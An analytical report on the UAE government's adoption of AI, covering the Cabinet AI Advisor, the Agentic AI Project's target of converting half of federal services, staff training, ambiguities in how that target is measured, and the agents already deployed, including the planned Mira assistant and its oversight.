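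It is unclear whether the system started work in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, an undated web page, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of all the boards. But the page is one sentence long and closely follows the announcement, so it may only restate the plan. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* also reported that the system had been on federal boards since January, but the same newsletter reported the 70% forecast as an actual result.

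The Cabinet's own account of its first meeting of 2026 suggests that the AI system had not joined. Ministers reviewed 20 years of achievements, and the section on AI covers the first AI minister, the national strategy and the Regulatory Intelligence Office. It does not mention a new AI member of the Cabinet, although the system was due that month. The omission might be because the review covered the years up to 2025, but a government so proud of its firsts would have had good reason to announce that an AI had joined the meeting.

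In its September statement, Dubai Media Office called the Cabinet AI Advisor a new system and did not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System. However, both systems analyse government business and give advice without making the final decisions. The Cabinet AI Advisor serves the Cabinet and the renamed Ministerial Development Council, the first two bodies on the June 2025 list.

The Cabinet AI Advisor therefore probably carries out the 2025 plan for those two bodies, about eight months late, whether or not it uses the same technology. It is less likely that an earlier system had been advising ministers since January without publicity and that the new one replaced or extended it. Neither possibility accounts for the boards of federal entities and government companies, which the September statement did not mention. There seems to be no public example of a board using the system.

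The change of name may also be significant, because the government presented the AI as a member of the Cabinet in 2025 and as a system that supports ministers in 2026. The later description is easier to reconcile with Al Hammadi's statement that authority must remain human.

### Why the government wants AI in this role

Officials have given several reasons for bringing AI into lawmaking and the Cabinet, some better supported by evidence than others. They cite speed most often. When Sheikh Mohammed introduced the Cabinet AI Advisor, he said he wanted "faster and more accurate decisions", but he did not say how long decisions take now or how often they are wrong.

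He also emphasised continuity. His first message to government teams that day was that they do not wait for perfect conditions to keep delivering, and he said the trust the UAE had built over decades guaranteed that its journey would continue. Software that works day and night suits that message, but officials have not cited a delay or interruption that the system would have prevented.

In April 2026 the government said that agentic AI would cut operating costs, raise productivity and make services faster and more proactive, so that an office could act before a person applies. The announcement gave no estimate of the savings. Dubai Media Office traced the plan back through 20 years of online services, mobile services and a national digital identity called UAE Pass. This record shows that the government can move services online on a large scale. It is weaker evidence for using AI to advise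 ministers, which is a different kind of work.

International standing is probably the best-documented motive, because the government regularly measures it. The Cabinet's January review counted 279 international indicators on which the UAE ranked first, and Sheikh Mohammed said that the country was exporting its model of government to more than 55 others. At an AI strategy session the President attended in November 2025, participants reaffirmed the aim of strengthening the UAE's position as a leading global hub for the technology, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025). In July 2025, the Cabinet's General Secretariat set up a platform for regulatory innovation with the World Economic Forum, which Aletihad's *General Secretariat of Cabinet and World Economic Forum launch Global Regulatory Innovation* (2025)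 linked to the country's standing as a leader in the field.

The government presented its AI minister, its Regulatory Intelligence Office and its Agentic AI Project as world firsts. A country that wants to be first has to announce its plans early, which may be one reason the UAE has published many targets for AI but few results.

The Financial Times called the lawmaking plan the UAE's most radical attempt to harness a technology in which the country had invested billions, and noted that MGX had backed a $30 billion AI infrastructure fund run by the investment company BlackRock. A state that has invested so heavily in AI has an obvious interest in showing that it works at home, though the newspaper did not claim that the UAE was changing its lawmaking to help these investments.

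McBride said that the autocratic UAE had had an "easier time" with sweeping digitalisation than many democracies, because it can move fast and experiment. The plan's beginnings support him, since the Cabinet created the Regulatory Intelligence Office at a single meeting and the Federal National Council could not have stopped it. His argument explains why the government is able to follow such a plan more than why it wants to.

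AI lawmaking could make companies more or less competitive. Chowdhry expects rules to change more often and the authorities to monitor businesses more closely, in real time. A company gains when the government quickly repeals an outdated rule, but it also has to pay lawyers and retrain staff whenever the rules change. Al Hammadi has said the system should also show the government when to deregulate, so companies could end up with fewer rules, but ones that change more often.

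## What does moving half of government to agentic AI require, and how is it measured?

The Cabinet AI Advisor serves a few dozen ministers, but the Agentic AI Project as a whole has to change the daily work of about 50 federal entities and 80,000 employees by April 2028. The government needs people in charge of the change at every level, records that AI agents can read, staff who know how to use the agents, and a way to tell when half of the work has moved to agentic AI. Most of the organisation now exists, but the government has published very little about how it will measure the result.

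### Who runs the project

Sheikh Mansour oversees the project and chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council supervises AI plans and also monitors how well federal entities carry out government policies in general, according to Dubai Media Office. This wider role should help it notice if an entity launches an agent while its ordinary work gets worse.

Mohammad Al Gergawi is in charge of execution. The government called the group he chairs a taskforce in April and an executive committee in May, and by 19 June Emarat Al Youm was calling it a national committee. These are probably three names for one body. At the national retreat on 20 May, Al Gergawi divided the work into five tracks. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tracks and their leaders.

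| Track | Leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | Train 80,000 federal employees |
| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for AI | Set procedures for adopting AI agents, approve systems, provide secure infrastructure |
| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the Cabinet | Move 50% of internal operations, such as finance and procurement |
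| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Make complex decisions ten times faster and 100% better |
| Government services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Move 50% of government services |

Most of these people work at the centre of government, in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs or the Cabinet's secretariat, while the officials who know how to process a visa or a customs declaration work elsewhere. The Cabinet therefore also required each federal entity to form a team, led by the entity's minister or head and made up of the managers responsible for services, operations, digital work and AI.

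The team has to convert at least 50% of the entity's services and operations to agentic AI. It also sets the targets and chooses the indicators for assessing the change, according to Dubai Media Office. A customs authority, for example, probably knows better than a central committee what good customs work looks like. But the team's leader has a personal interest in the outcome, because the government will assess ministers and directors general on their part in the project.

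Sheikh Mohammed announced the assessment in April and said it would cover a leader's ability to adopt the change, speed in applying the new standards, understanding of new technology, and mastery of AI tools. None of these criteria measures results for the public, such as fewer mistakes or shorter waits. He did not say who would carry out the assessment or what would happen to a leader who did badly.

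The UAE has also brought AI, data and cybersecurity together under a new Cabinet-level authority, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. Combining them makes sense, because an agent that reads medical records to renew a driving licence raises questions about all three. It is less clear how the authority will share the work with Al Gergawi's committee. The authority could slow down entities that are rushing to launch agents if it sets security rules and can refuse a launch, but if its main job is to promote AI, it will have much the same incentives as those entities.

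### From the April framework to the November strategy

The April framework called for entities to redesign their policies and procedures around what AI can do, rather than just add AI to existing ones. They were to do this in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before any wider rollout.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved two data policies that attracted little attention, although agents will depend on them. Under one, the government should collect each piece of information once and let federal bodies, the emirates and private companies share it securely. The other defines which digital record is the official source. An agent renewing a driving licence, for example, might find two different dates of birth for the applicant. A clerk could ask her which is right, but the agent needs a rule for which database to use. Without one, it may stop or continue with the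 wrong date.

On 18 May the Cabinet approved the list of services for the first phase, in four categories: citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement did not include the services' names or number, so nobody outside the government can compare the list with what entities later launch.

The first short deadline was set in June, when more than 300 officials from 50 federal entities met in Dubai. Each entity had to launch at least one service or operation using agentic AI within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. More than 140 of the officials examined ten areas of internal administration, including human resources, procurement, legislative affairs, internal audit and facilities management.

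There were four criteria for choosing what to convert: the number of transactions, the effect on the people served, the maturity of the process, and the readiness of the data. These criteria can conflict, as when a busy service has poor data. An entity with only 90 days will tend to pick work with clean data and a settled procedure, even if few people use it. That is a sensible way to learn, but these early projects may be weak evidence of how well agents will handle harder ones.

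There seems to be no public count of how many entities met the deadline. The workshop took place around 10 June, so the 90 days ended around 8 September. Aletihad reported that on 9 September the Ministerial Council reviewed the projects that entities had submitted, which were to launch "in the coming phase". This suggests that many entities had a proposal by then but no working service. Some may already have launched theirs, since the government had unveiled four agents in May, before the deadline was set.

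In August the project expanded from services and administration to policy work. More than 100 federal officials attended the workshop that opened this part, Al Hashimi's strategic track. According to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), the track has seven pillars: government strategies and projects, anticipating future trends, policymaking, the organisation and governance of federal entities, government performance, the country's competitiveness abroad, and new ways of working.

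The officials discussed a timeline, a scheme for classifying tasks, and ways to stop government entities from duplicating each other's work. The classification could be very useful if it separates tasks an agent may finish alone from those that need a person's approval, but the government has not published it. The pillar on government performance is unusual because AI might help assess how well the government is doing, including how well it is adopting AI.

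In October, about a month into the project's second phase, the Ministerial Council discussed a plan to launch AI assistants in stages and the results of connecting ministries to the shared FedAI technical platform, according to Emarat Al Youm. On 25 November the Cabinet approved the strategy, with numerical targets for speed, quality and security.

By then, seven of the project's 24 months had passed. Entities had chosen their projects, and some had probably begun building them, before the Cabinet approved the targets the projects are supposed to meet. But the council had reviewed the main targets in September, so ministers may have known roughly what to expect.

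Federal entities cannot convert half of their services by the deadline at the pace of the June order, which was 50 services in the first three months. They offered 1,633 digital services in 2025, and half of that is 817. If all 50 entities had launched a service on time, they would have converted about 3% of the total. To reach half, they would then have had to convert another 767 in the 17 months between the strategy's approval and the deadline, or about 45 a month. Entities will probably get faster as they learn and share software, so the project will not necessarily fail.

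### Training 80,000 employees

The training programme covers the whole federal workforce, from ministers to new recruits. It divides them into five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff, and employees who will train the others. The government is developing a learning platform that uses agentic AI to adapt each person's course to their job and current skills.

Its main academic partner is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Aletihad's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with MBZUAI* (2026) describes practical courses in which employees build, manage and use agents for government work. The courses also cover responsible use, and there are separate courses for senior leaders.

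In November the government added nine companies to provide courses, labs and workshops: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Ata describes these partnerships as meant for Emirati employees, although the programme as a whole covers all federal staff.

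Companies that sell AI, computing or consulting know their products well, and their engineers can show an official how to set up an agent in an afternoon. Officials also need to learn when an agent is the wrong tool, or when a competitor's cheaper product would do. Suppliers have less reason to teach that, so the university's part of the programme matters more than its smaller share of the publicity suggests.

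It is also unclear what an employee must be able to do to count as trained. Al Gergawi spoke of turning all 80,000 into experts in agentic AI, while Sheikh Mohammed spoke of training them in its tools and technologies. A receptionist may need only a morning's lesson on passing a request to an agent, but a tax auditor has to learn to spot plausible but wrong recommendations, which probably takes months of practice with real cases. Counting completed courses would not capture this difference.

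By early December, there seemed to be no published figure for how many federal employees had been trained. Bayoumi (2026), in *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reported that more than 95% of the 30,000-plus employees of Abu Dhabi's emirate government had completed AI training. That much-quoted figure describes the emirate's separate training programme, though it is easy to mistake for a federal figure. If the federal programme has the same deadline as the rest of the project, it needs to train about 3,500 people a month from its approval in May 2026.

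### What will happen to jobs?

Al Gergawi said at the May retreat that AI frees people rather than replacing them, giving them more time for their families, new businesses and creative work. He also set a target for the 80,000 trained employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000, which is hard to reconcile with this promise.

In the same speech he cited global studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors. A 40% gain would give 80,000 employees the capacity of 112,000. The target is a 900% gain, and he did not explain how the government would achieve or measure it. Even counting a ministry's output is difficult, because an agent that sends ten times as many letters does not necessarily help people ten times as much.

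If the government does get the 40% gain, it could do its present work with about 57,000 people, or keep all 80,000 and do more, such as inspecting more factories or answering applications that now wait for weeks. The choice depends on budgets as well as technology. One of the project's stated aims is to reduce operating costs, and salaries are a large part of those in most governments. Officials do not seem to have announced job cuts or ruled them out.

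The government will link the training directly to employees' promotions, appointments and performance evaluations, which should fill the courses quickly. This link may also discourage staff from reporting that an agent is making their work harder, because the complaint could look like a failure to learn.

### Half of what?

Officials have described the 50% goal in several ways since April. The differences in wording are small, but they affect what the government has to do.

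| Date (2026) | Half of what? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | "sectors and services", and also "sectors, services, and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| May | "services and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| May | "government work" | Aletihad |
| June | operations, procedures and services (from the Arabic) | Emarat Al Youm |
| August | "operations, services, and tasks" | Webindia123 |
| November | "sectors, services and processes" | Gokulan |
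| November | "operations, procedures and services" | Ata |

Sectors, such as health and education, are the easiest to convert, at least on paper. A health ministry with a single agent for booking appointments could say that its sector had adopted agentic AI. Half of all sectors might reach that point within months, with almost no change to their work.

Services are easier to count because the government publishes their number. Operations and procedures are internal to each entity, and there is no published total to take half of. A finance manager might count paying an invoice as one operation, while someone else might count checking the invoice, approving it and making the payment as three. Tasks are smaller still. A visa department that automates one task in each of its procedures has done far less than one that automates half of its procedures completely.

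Combining the categories could also hide a failure in one of them. For example, an entity with 100 public services and 300 internal operations could convert half of the total by converting 200 operations and no services, and the people who use its services would notice no change. Al Gergawi's tracks guard against this to some extent because they set separate 50% targets for services and operations, but only if the government reports the two figures separately.

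The descriptions of a converted service also differ. In April the aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, from May, describes models that make decisions independently. The June and November versions refer to models supported by agentic AI, which is a much lower standard. If a licensing officer decides every case herself but lets an agent collect the documents, the service is supported by agentic AI but isn't autonomous.

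The weaker version may well be the better policy for many services, particularly where a mistake would be hard to reverse. But the government can set out to do one version and report the other. It would help if it published, for each entity, how many services have an agent that completes cases alone, how many have one that prepares cases for a person to approve, and how many have one that only answers questions.

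### How converting half the services could affect 6% or 94% of transactions

The 308 million digital transactions of 2025 were spread over 1,633 services, an average of about 189,000 each. The number probably varies enormously between services, because millions of people need an identity card or a residence permit, while very few need, say, a permit to import a particular laboratory chemical.

The government has not published transaction counts for each service, so the following split is invented. Suppose the busiest 163 services, about 10% of the total, handle 90% of transactions, or 277.2 million. The other 1,470 share the remaining 30.8 million equally, at about 21,000 each.

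If the government converts 817 services, it can truthfully announce that it has moved half of its digital services to agentic AI. If all 817 come from the less-used group, they account for 17.1 million transactions, less than 6% of the total. If they are the 163 most-used services and 654 of the less-used ones, they account for 290.9 million, or 94%.

Measuring the target by the number of services can also make a good choice look like a failure. If the government converted only the 163 busiest services, and did it well, it would reach 90% of transactions but miss the target badly, because those are only 10% of services.

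In June, officials used the number of transactions as one criterion for choosing projects, so the government is clearly aware that some services matter more than others. But none of the announced targets refers to a share of transactions.

Measuring the share of transactions that agents handle would also have problems. The UAE has about 11 million people, so 308 million transactions a year is about 28 per person. Companies account for some of these, but the total probably also includes very small actions. If checking the status of an application counts as a transaction, an agent that answers such queries could quickly raise the share without deciding any applications.

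Even after a service is converted, most applicants may keep using the old online form if it remains available. The government should therefore count only the transactions that the agent completes, not those that an employee has to finish or repeat.

Finally, the number of services can change. In April the Cabinet adopted a code for simplifying government services and reducing bureaucracy, so entities may merge or abolish some of the 1,633. If 400 disappeared, half of the total would be 617 services instead of 817. This need not be a way to game the target, since abolishing a pointless permit is better for the public than building an agent to issue it. To keep the measure clear, the government would only have to publish the original list and the changes to it.

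Two other figures from 2025 could serve as partial baselines. Customer satisfaction with "priority services" rose to 92%, and entities completed 471 digital transformation projects. The satisfaction rate would be worth following if the government used the same survey for the same services every year, but it could rise by only eight points, while a badly designed agent could lower it by much more. The number of projects would be a poor measure because a new payment page and a redesigned visa system would each count as one.

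### What are the November targets measured against?

As Gokulan reports, the strategy of 25 November has targets beyond the 50% goal and the training programme. The government is to cut the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies by at least 50%, and improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. At least 90% of its agentic AI models and systems are to run within secure government infrastructure.

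The first two are improvements, so judging them requires a baseline, and neither seems to have a public one.

To measure time, the government has to decide whether to count officials' working time or applicants' waiting time. Suppose a permit takes ten days, but an official works on the application for only 40 minutes and it sits in a queue the rest of the time. If an agent cuts the official's work to 20 minutes, it halves the entity's working time, but the applicant still waits almost ten days. To halve her wait, the entity would have to shorten the queue, which may depend on how quickly another ministry replies.

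The measured improvement also depends on the starting date. Federal entities have been simplifying their procedures for years, so a comparison with 2020 would credit the agents with improvements made long before they existed. A comparison with the months just before each launch would be fairer, provided the entity does not choose an unusually slow month.

The November target, to cut the time it takes to develop strategies by at least 50%, is more modest than the one Al Gergawi gave in May, when he said that complex decisions should become ten times faster. If a strategy takes ten months to develop, a 50% cut brings that down to five months, and a tenfold increase in speed brings it down to one. The lower target is easier to believe. The two targets cover slightly different things, and it is not clear whether the November one replaces the one from May.

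Quality is harder to define. An entity that already gets 95% of its decisions right cannot become 90% more accurate, because it would have to get about 180% of them right. The target may mean 90% fewer errors, which would reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, but confirming this would require checking a large number of decisions by hand. The target may also mean that outputs should score 90% on some scale, in which case an entity at 95% has already met it.

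The May target of a 100% improvement in decision accuracy has the same problem, more severely. If it means eliminating every error, no government will meet it. If it means doubling accuracy, only an entity that now gets at least half of its decisions wrong could meet it.

There may be no accepted standard of accuracy for policy decisions. An error in a tax assessment can be measured, for example as 300 dirhams, but a strategy on desertification may turn out badly because of poor analysis or because it rained less than expected, and it takes years to find out which.

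The security target is the easiest of the three to check because it is a share of the systems in use. Checking it takes a full list of those systems and a definition of secure infrastructure, but no earlier measurement. Because the target counts systems, it would let a government with 500 agents run 50 outside secure infrastructure, even though those 50 might handle the most sensitive records or the most transactions. A rule that certain kinds of data must never leave government infrastructure would protect people better than a percentage.

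### The risk of rewarding speed

Governments often have good reason to pressure their managers, because officials can delay a new system for years with pilots and committees. A minister whose assessment depends on progress has a reason to remove obstacles. The two-year deadline has already made 50 entities survey their work and propose projects in a single summer.

The same pressure affects what managers report. Suppose one hypothetical director general adds an assistant to 30 seldom-used application forms and announces 30 converted services after six months. Another spends the same six months on a single service with 5 million transactions a year. In testing, she finds that the agent wrongly rejects 2% of applications, which would be 100,000 a year at full volume, so she postpones the launch. The first director would do much better on an assessment of speed, because the second has no converted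 services to report.

She may decide to launch next time. She could also describe an older automated system as agentic AI, split one service into three before converting it, or report a launch and say nothing when employees quietly go back to the old method. She could do all of this without lying outright. The problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When a government rewards people for improving a measure, the measure becomes a less reliable guide to what the government wanted.

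Officials at every level of this project have an incentive not to discover that, say, half of the converted services don't work properly. The head of each entity leads the team that chooses its indicators, and the entity reports to a committee whose success depends on reaching 50%. In May, before entities had finished surveying their work, the committee's chair, Al Gergawi, said he was confident the government would exceed the target.

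Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project, has described success in broader terms. In September he said the aim was a tangible effect on efficiency, the quality of services and speed of execution. In October he wrote that a government's future depends less on the technology it owns than on its ability to turn it into lasting value for development. He therefore seems to want more than a high number of launches. These broader aims would change how managers behave only if they were part of the assessment of each minister and director general, and the published criteria do not include them.

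The continuous assessment promised in April could correct some of these distortions. The government already has an AI system that monitors its performance, tracking more than 150 million data points a month and producing over 50,000 insights a year, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first AI government service bundles*. Divided among 50 entities, that is about four insights per entity every working day. Such a system could show that hardly anybody was using a service that an entity had reported launching, or that waiting times had not fallen.

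It would be worse at finding wrong decisions, because a wrongly rejected application looks the same in the data as a correctly rejected one. Somebody has to examine the case again to tell them apart. If an agent decides 100,000 applications a year, a central team could draw 400 of them at random and have experienced officials decide them afresh, without seeing the agent's answer. An error rate of 2% would produce about eight mistakes in the sample, enough to show a problem but not to measure the error rate precisely. The team would also need a sample of decisions people made before the launch for comparison, since people make mistakes too.

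Entities should not choose their own samples, and the people who check the samples should preferably not work for the committee that has to reach 50%. The state auditor could check them, or the new authority for AI and data could if its duties allow.

The government also has to be willing to act on a bad result. The April framework makes wider rollout depend on the assessment, so a failing agent should not spread to more services. But the deadline is fixed, so a director who stops an agent in early 2028 will have little time to replace it. If the government counted a well-documented decision to stop as good performance, the director who postponed her launch would have a result to report.

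## Which AI agents already work in UAE government, and which are promised?

The government uses the word "launch" for systems at different stages. It launched four AI agents in May 2026. It launched Mira, its AI assistant for the public, in November, but nobody can use Mira until March 2027. A few federal bodies have published figures for AI that already handles calls or tax refunds, though they seldom describe it as agentic. The table shows where each system stood in early December 2026. VAT is value added tax, which the UAE charges at 5% on most sales.

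| System | Who runs it | Stage | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support | Not disclosed | Launched in May, extent of use unknown | None |
| Call centre AI | Ministry of Finance | In use | 97% of enquiries resolved at first contact |
| AI checks on VAT refunds for new homes | Federal Tax Authority | In use | None for the AI's part |
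| AI platform for tourists' VAT refunds | Federal Tax Authority | In use | Refund within one business day |
| Agentic AI for six financial tasks | Ministry of Finance | In trial in September | None |
| Trade licence renewal | Emirate of Ajman | First case completed in July | One renewal |
| Mira | Federal government | Announced, due from March 2027 | None |
| AI accelerator | Emirate of Dubai | Announced in October | None |

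### The four agents launched in May

At the retreat on 20 May, Sheikh Mohammed announced agents for procurement, tax audit, technical support and "customer happiness", the government's usual term for customer service. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, describes the purpose of each in one sentence.

The procurement agent helps the employees who buy goods and services for the state. If a ministry wanted 400 laptops, such an agent could look up what other ministries had paid, draft the specification and set the bids side by side for an official to choose the winner. The account does not list the records the real agent reads, so it may do all of this or only move paperwork between departments.

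The customer service agent finds information for the employees who answer the public, so a wrong answer would reach a caller only if the employee repeated it. The technical support agent may have more freedom, because it "manages IT services" as well as helping technical staff. That could mean sorting fault reports, or restarting a server without asking anyone, which would require much more access.

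The National wrote that AI agents work with limited supervision, but in most official descriptions the agent helps an employee, who does the rest of the work. This is a sensible way to start because the employee already knows what a normal purchase or tax return looks like.

Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* described the launch as the programme's move to "live operational deployment". That may be true, but no public record seems to show which entities run the agents, how many people use them or how many cases they have handled.

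At the same retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, who heads Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, said it had more than 115 AI agents in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing. He said it had also trained 20,000 employees to build models for their own jobs, and that 3,000 of those models were active. He put the use of agentic AI at 80% over the previous 90 days but did not explain what the percentage measured. As a company, ADNOC does not count towards the federal target, but its experience makes it more believable that agents can do this sort of office work.

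Later evidence suggests that federal procurement had not changed much by the autumn. In September the Ministry of Finance was still exploring how agentic AI could help with six tasks, according to Al Bayan's *وزارة المالية توظّف الذكاء الاصطناعي لتطوير 6 مجالات* (2026). These were procurement, preparing the budget, moving money between budget headings, handling requests to set or change federal fees, payroll and closing the annual accounts.

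The ministry invited its partners and customers to discuss what the AI could do in each area, what data it would need, how people would review its work, and which controls had to be in place before adoption. The agent launched in May might belong to another entity or do a narrower job. But the ministry probably would not have asked such basic questions if a mature procurement agent were already widely used across the government.

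### Inside a tax audit

The tax audit agent's likely role is easier to establish, because the Federal Tax Authority's audits follow a known sequence. The authority is probably the agent's user because it collects federal taxes, though the official account does not name it as such.

The authority first decides whom to audit. In February 2026 it had about 710,000 registrants for corporate tax and 573,000 for VAT (Dubai Protocol, *Maktoum bin Mohamed reviews FTA's development plans*, 2026), far more than its auditors could examine. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025), it selects cases by risk rather than at random.

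AI already has a part in this. In Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE's evolving tax ecosystem*, the authority's director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, listed risk assessment and data analysis among its uses of AI. But he did not mention the agent, and the government says the agent's job is to verify data and review tax, which mostly happens after selection.

Next, the authority sends the company a formal notice with strict deadlines. The company supplies its records, and the auditor checks them and asks questions, often over several rounds.

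A furniture shop might, for example, declare sales of 4 million dirhams on its VAT returns and revenue of 4.6 million for corporate tax. An agent with access to both filings could find the difference of 600,000 dirhams in seconds. If the difference is undeclared sales, the shop owes 30,000 dirhams in VAT. But it might be income from a branch in Oman, on which the UAE charges no VAT. The agent could draft a request for the branch's accounts, compare them with the returns and write a summary. The auditor would then accept the explanation, ask another question or demand the tax.

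The official description covers only the first part of this example, checking the data. It does not specify whether the agent also drafts questions or proposes an amount, or whether an auditor who disagrees with the agent must give a reason. A company's right to challenge the result is a separate legal matter.

The authority's staff also have an older tool, FTAGPT, which answers their questions about tax law, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). An auditor could ask it how the law treats a foreign branch, but it would not search for the missing 600,000 dirhams.

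The government expects the agent to improve compliance, speed up audits and raise the quality of the results, but has published no figures for any of these. More checks would not be enough to show that the agent works, because the number was already rising quickly before the agent existed. The authority made 93,000 inspection visits in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023.

More checks can also do harm. If the agent wrongly questioned 1% of corporate taxpayers, about 7,100 would have to search for old invoices. The authority could guard against this by publishing how often auditors confirm the errors the agent flags, and how often they find errors in returns chosen at random.

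### AI that federal bodies already use

The authority's VAT refund for new homes is the best-documented example of AI used as part of a longer federal process. Emirati citizens who build a house can reclaim the VAT on its construction. When the municipality issues a building permit or completion certificate, the authority's Maskan app creates a refund request and notifies the owner. The app automatically adds invoices from registered suppliers to the owner's account, and AI checks the amounts and the suppliers' tax numbers. The owner then completes the remaining steps online.

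This is close to the aim of the Agentic AI Project, since the government acts before the citizen applies and several bodies share their data. But the steps seem to follow a fixed order, whereas an agent would work out the order for itself. The authority had refunded about 3.72 billion dirhams by the end of March 2026. That figure covers the whole period since the service began and depends mostly on how many citizens build houses, so it does not measure what the AI has added.

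By October the authority also had an AI platform that could refund tourists' VAT within one business day, according to Varghese in *UAE tourist VAT refunds cut to one business day*. Earlier in the year, its self-service kiosks had taken an average of 70 seconds to process a request. The 70 seconds is probably the time to approve a claim, and the one business day the time for the money to arrive, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

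The Ministry of Finance has published the fullest results, for a call centre that uses generative AI. The software answers enquiries at any hour, finds passages in the ministry's guides, transcribes calls, gives employees feedback and assesses callers' mood from their words and tone of voice. In the first half of 2026, the centre resolved 97.11% of enquiries at first contact, against a target of 90%, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026). Callers waited an average of 8 seconds, against a target of 20, and fewer than 2% hung up before getting an answer.

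The ministry credits these good results to AI, but it compared them only with its targets and not with the same months of 2025, so the centre may have done nearly as well before. The ministry did not mention the customer service agent launched in May, which cannot explain most of the results because only six weeks of the half-year remained.

The 90-day order in June should have added about 50 services or operations to this list. Few, if any, seem to have been publicly reported with both a named owner and a measured result.

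### What Mira is to do

In August the national committee in charge of the project published a guide to designing agentic services. Mohammed bin Tuleiah, who leads the project's work on services, presented it to federal officials, Emarat Al Youm reported. Under the new design, applicants only have to say what they want, and the assistant deals with all the bodies involved. Bin Tuleiah said the government would judge an assistant by whether it completed the service, not by how many messages it exchanged.

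Mira is an AI assistant planned to do this across the federal government. People are meant to be able to speak to it in their own languages, which matters because most UAE residents are foreigners. It is also meant to prepare the necessary documents, using information that government bodies already hold. The first services, from March 2027, will include residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and health care, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. The government wants all its services on Mira by the end of 2027.

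That leaves ten months, so if "all" means all 1,633 federal digital services, entities will have to connect about 163 a month. The Cabinet has ordered every federal entity to connect its services by set dates and is forming executive teams to speed up the work, Gulf News reported. On 30 November officials held a workshop at Expo City Dubai to help entities prepare, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE's AI-powered government assistant 'Mira'* (2026).

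Connecting a service to Mira is easier than changing how the service works. An application that Mira fills in correctly may still wait in the same official's queue, but the government could describe the service as supported by agentic AI. If it connected every service on schedule, it could report that it had converted 100% of its services four months before the deadline for converting half.

Two academics quoted by Al Bayan suggested better ways to measure Mira's success. El Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, would measure the time it saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions it completes at the first attempt. Saleh Al Hamouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, would also measure how many procedures it abolishes and how much the public trusts it.

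The share of transactions that Mira completes at the first attempt would be especially informative because of the volume. If Mira handled as many transactions as federal entities did online in 2025 and completed 99% of them at the first attempt, about 3 million a year would still need another attempt or an employee's help.

Al Hamouri expects Mira to do the routine work while employees keep handling complex decisions, exceptional cases and oversight. He thinks the greatest challenge will be institutional and human, because staff who now process transactions will have to learn to manage the systems that take over that work.

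### Who would control Mira?

Before Mira can act for someone, it has to establish who that person is and what they have agreed to. Officials do not seem to have explained how it will do either. UAE Pass, the national digital identity, is the obvious way to log in, but it would only establish the person's identity.

An engineer from Kerala might ask Mira, in Malayalam, to renew the residence permits of his wife and baby son. Logging in proves who he is, but Mira still needs to confirm that he sponsors both of them and can apply on their behalf. His wife also needs to have passed a medical test. Mira needs only confirmation that she passed, but a connection to her health records could reveal far more, and her husband cannot consent to that for her. He should also see the fee before Mira charges him.

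A careful design would ask for each permission separately, when Mira needs it. This would be slower, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them all without reading. A single permission at the start would be more convenient, but the engineer might not realise how much he had agreed to.

These questions become harder if Mira acts before anyone asks. The government also wants to predict people's needs and meet them before they arise, according to *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026), an editorial in The National that praised the project. Renewing a permit shortly before it expires would save many families from a fine. But if the engineer's family is about to move back to Kerala, he would pay for permits that nobody needs. A reminder with a button to approve the renewal would give most families the same benefit and avoid that mistake.

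In *Mira is a milestone* (2026), Aisha Bin Bishr, a former head of Dubai's digital government office, argues that the next stage depends on people being in control of their AI agents. For a user of Mira, control would mean at least being able to see which records it had read, limit it to certain services, and stop a request before it became final.

Control is also difficult because Mira would serve both the user and the government. The government calls it a personal assistant, but also owns it and decides the user's applications. If the engineer asked a lawyer whether a few weeks of unregistered freelance work could affect his permit, the lawyer would keep the question confidential. Users need to know whether their conversations with Mira would be confidential too, or whether the immigration authorities could read them.

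In October, Omar Al Olama announced a "control tower" to track AI agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia. It could, for example, help officials notice if Mira was rejecting too many school applications. The system would give the government more control over its agents, but it might not give more control to the people they serve.

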